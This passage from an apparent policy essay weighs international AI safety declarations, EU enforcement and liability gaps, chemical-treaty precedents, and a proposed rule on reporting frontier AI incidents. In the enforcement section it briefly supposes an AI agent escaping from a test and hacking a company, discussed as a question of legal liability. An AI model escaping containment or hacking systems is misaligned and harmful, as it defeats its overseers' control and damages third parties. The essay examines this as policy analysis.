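The UAE could act most quickly on the Call because the government of Abu Dhabi owns the Technology Innovation Institute and could, without passing a law, order it to submit every model for outside testing. But the UAE depends on American chips and needs Washington's permission to import them, so joining a coalition that penalised the United States would be a much bigger risk.

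South Korea already has a law with safety requirements for the largest models. The government also has a reason to avoid new limits, because it is helping Korean companies build models that could reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI.

A strict limit, such as MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would require France and the UAE to give up kinds of development that their companies had done years earlier. Falcon 180B, which the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, took almost four times that much compute to train, based on its published size and training data. Epoch AI estimates that a 2024 model from the French company Mistral took about twenty times as much as the limit.

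The objection is strong against the texts signed so far, but it does not apply to every possible limit. If Norway refused to let untested models onto its market, Norwegian companies and hospitals would have to wait for new products or do without them. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but it would lose export revenue if it withheld ASML's machines. States without frontier developers can therefore give up access, sales and good relations with a powerful ally, though complying with the Call or the Paris declaration involves none of these sacrifices.

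### False assurance and delay

A weak text can also do harm if people mistake it for a solution. After signing a declaration, a minister can truthfully tell parliament that the government is working with its partners on AI safety, which may make a stronger law seem less urgent. A company can likewise cite its voluntary promises to argue against regulation.

Google's experience with an earlier set of promises shows how little may happen after a possible breach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they assess severe risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it for several weeks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Neither side could settle the argument because the Seoul text set no precise deadline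 and named no independent judge, and it included no penalty for a breach.

Negotiations also take up officials' time. This matters most in small countries, where the same few people may write the national AI law, attend the summits and answer questions about both.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the September Call as too hesitant. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology itself. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable for what their systems do. He argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end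 if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement could start much sooner than a treaty. The EU can already fine developers and restrict their models, but by late November it had publicly used only its power to ask questions. One large fine would probably change developers' behaviour more than another declaration.

Prison sentences would be much harder to obtain. American and European hacking laws generally require prosecutors to prove that someone intended to break into a computer system. An executive whose AI agent escaped from a test could say that nobody wanted it to. That defence would weaken if escapes kept happening, because a company that ignored repeated warnings would look reckless. Even so, recklessness may not be enough to convict.

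EU liability law also has gaps. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for AI. New EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but they would not help a company that an AI agent had hacked.

Existing law also has very few provisions on how powerful a model may be, and many of the Call's signatories have no AI law to enforce. Kenya cannot impose fines like the EU's until its parliament passes a similar law. Governments could enforce the laws they have while negotiating new ones, so AlgorithmWatch's criticism applies mainly to governments that use the negotiations as a reason to postpone enforcement.

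### How a weak text can become a binding one

Supporters of declarations reply that governments rarely accept strict rules at the first attempt. International rules on dangerous chemicals are a good example. In the 1980s, poorer countries complained that companies were selling them pesticides that richer countries had banned or restricted, often without telling them. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary scheme in which importing countries received information about listed chemicals and could decide whether to accept them. Governments appointed national offices to handle these decisions, which exporting countries were expected to respect.

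In 1998 governments turned the scheme into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004. Exporting members are now legally required to ensure that their companies respect an importing member's decision. China joined in 2005, while the United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Countries that mostly imported a risky product had helped create binding rules for the countries that made it, and middle powers want to do something similar with AI.

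The change was easier because the voluntary scheme already worked. Governments had a list of chemicals, offices to contact and nine years of experience, so they had less to argue about than if they had started with a general promise to trade responsibly.

Something similar may have happened with AI. In Seoul, companies promised openness and agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. About a dozen had done so by early 2025. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could see from the existing frameworks that developers could meet this requirement. But they might have passed the law without the Seoul summit, since several developers had published frameworks before the summit.

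Many weak agreements are never strengthened. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments could not agree on a treaty to protect forests, so they adopted a set of non-binding principles. After decades of meetings, there is still no global forest treaty, because countries with large forests do not want others to control how they use them. The United States and China may likewise resist outside control over superintelligence.

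A few parts of the Paris declaration could grow as the chemicals scheme did, particularly the repository of test results and the whistleblower channels. Officials will learn from running them, and a later treaty could make them compulsory. The September Call includes nothing comparable for officials to run, though it asks others to explore an institution.

### What research on treaties suggests about enforcement

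Making an agreement binding would not guarantee that it works. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 strongest. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

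The researchers also compared design features that negotiators can choose, and only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Provisions for transparency, complaints or oversight did not show this on their own. This is discouraging for the Council of Europe's convention, which relies on reports and discussion, and for any Manchester Compact that does the same.

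The study is less clear about why successful treaties work. It found that they work mainly by changing what governments see as normal, and less through slow legal processes. That fits Bower's account of the mine ban, in which states outside the treaty adapted to it without accepting a legal duty. Norms and enforcement may support each other, since a government is more likely to treat a rule as normal if it sees others punished for breaking it.

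Applying these results to AI calls for caution. Governments that ratify a treaty differ from those that do not, which makes its effect hard to isolate. States may also accept enforcement only when they already plan to comply, in which case the strongest treaties would look effective because of who joined them. The review included few studies of arms control, which is probably the closest comparison for a limit on frontier AI.

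The result for trade treaties is the most useful one for a coalition of middle powers. The coalition could write its safety rules as conditions for selling AI in a shared market, which would put them in the most successful category. But most trade treaties give companies more customers. A testing rule would burden companies first and offer market access in return, so the coalition should expect more resistance than the average trade agreement meets.

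### The Geneva summit

Governments will have another chance to agree on something firmer in June 2027, when Geneva hosts the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The summit falls in the middle of Britain's G20 presidency. A Geneva text does not need the approval of every G20 member, so middle powers could agree on a stricter version there and ask the G20 to adopt as much of it as possible. The two processes could also compete, with each government signing whichever text committed it to less.

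Geneva would not have to produce a treaty to do better than the September Call. Participants could, for instance, agree on this:

> By 30 June 2028, each signatory will require any developer that sells a frontier AI model in its market to report serious security incidents within five days, including incidents during internal testing. Signatories will share these reports with each other. A signatory without such a law by that date will lose access to the shared reports until it passes one.

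This would pass all five questions. Most of the Call's signatories have no such law. Passing one would take parliamentary time and might annoy Washington. Anyone could check whether a country had acted by the deadline, and a country that had not would lose something useful. It would be harder to catch a developer that hid an incident, but each government could fine developers for hiding incidents and protect employees who reported them.

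The proposal is also modest enough that many developers could accept it. Most of the leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which already gives signatories five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the proposal, they would mainly have to send similar reports to more governments and include what happens in their own laboratories.
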